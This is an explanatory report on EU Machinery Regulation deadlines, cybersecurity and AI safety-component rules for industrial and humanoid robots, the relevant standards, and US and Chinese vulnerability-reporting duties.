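The best reasons against postponement come from two German workplace safety researchers, who wrote before the industry's request. In KAN Brief's *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* (2025), they report that a German institute examined a range of machine control systems and found that people could often corrupt the emergency stop remotely "with surprising ease". They also warn that attackers could target all machines with the same control system at once, and say that the key elements of future security standards have been in the research literature for decades.

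The postponement would have lasted 325 days. In that time, a manufacturer that sells 1,000 robots a month could have sold about 10,700 more without meeting the new requirements, and some of those robots might run for 20 years. Because the standard is late, authorities have good reason to accept other kinds of evidence in the first year, but less reason to let new robots go without protection. The request also left out the part of section 1.2.1 on malicious attempts, so manufacturers would still have had to consider attackers from January 2027.

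The Machinery Regulation still appears to apply from 20 January 2027. The EU amended the regulation's rules on AI in July 2026, but official accounts of the amendment from August give the same starting date. The Commission plans to publish a guide to the regulation by then, with a part on corruption, but a guide published in January will come too late for robots already designed.

### AI that performs a safety function

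The July amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Before it, a camera system that uses AI to detect people and slow a robot could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's detailed rules for high-risk systems. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that those rules will now apply to machines through the Machinery Regulation instead. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them to that regulation's Annex III.

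They will cover subjects such as risk management, training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. Until then, the existing safety requirements, including those on corruption, apply, and manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to support their case.

Only some AI counts as high-risk. A UK government memorandum gives two conditions in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation also applies. The AI must work as a safety component, and the product must belong to a category for which the regulation provides independent assessment, even if the manufacturer can avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards. Devices that detect people are in such a category. Software that only plans faster routes isn't a safety component. The UK government expects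 few machines to qualify at present.

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. It is debatable whether this includes a neural network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale, such as a fixed version of the network that predicts whether a humanoid can stop without falling. If it doesn't, and no other category applies, the manufacturer can assess the network itself. A manufacturer of such a robot should settle this with an assessment body before completing the design.

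### Industrial robots and robots that balance

ISO 10218:2025, the main industrial robot standard, now includes requirements for cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety. It improves on the standards that Quarta and colleagues examined in 2017, but it doesn't replace the more detailed EN 50742 or IEC 62443. It also excludes consumer products and public service robots, so a certificate for a factory arm is little help in judging a robot that greets visitors in a shop. Another standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

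ISO 25785-1 is intended for industrial robots that must actively balance, including humanoids. It is still a committee draft and needs at least one more round of comments and voting before publication. A manufacturer that sells a humanoid in Europe in January 2027 must therefore show directly how the robot meets Annex III. For a robot like the G1, that includes explaining what the robot does when it receives a stop command in mid-stride and how the manufacturer protects the balancing software from changes. A buyer can ask for this explanation without waiting for the standard.

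### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal law like Annex III for robots. Its workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no robot standard and relies on general duties and rules for machinery. The American version of ISO 10218:2025, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020. Makers of networked medical devices, such as surgical robots, must give federal regulators a plan for handling vulnerabilities. An American factory owner who wants five years of logs or updates will usually have to negotiate for them.

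Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone is exploiting it. The European deadline is shorter but applies only when attackers are exploiting the flaw. A Chinese company such as Unitree must follow both sets of rules for robots it sells in Europe, so one flaw in a shared codebase can trigger both deadlines.
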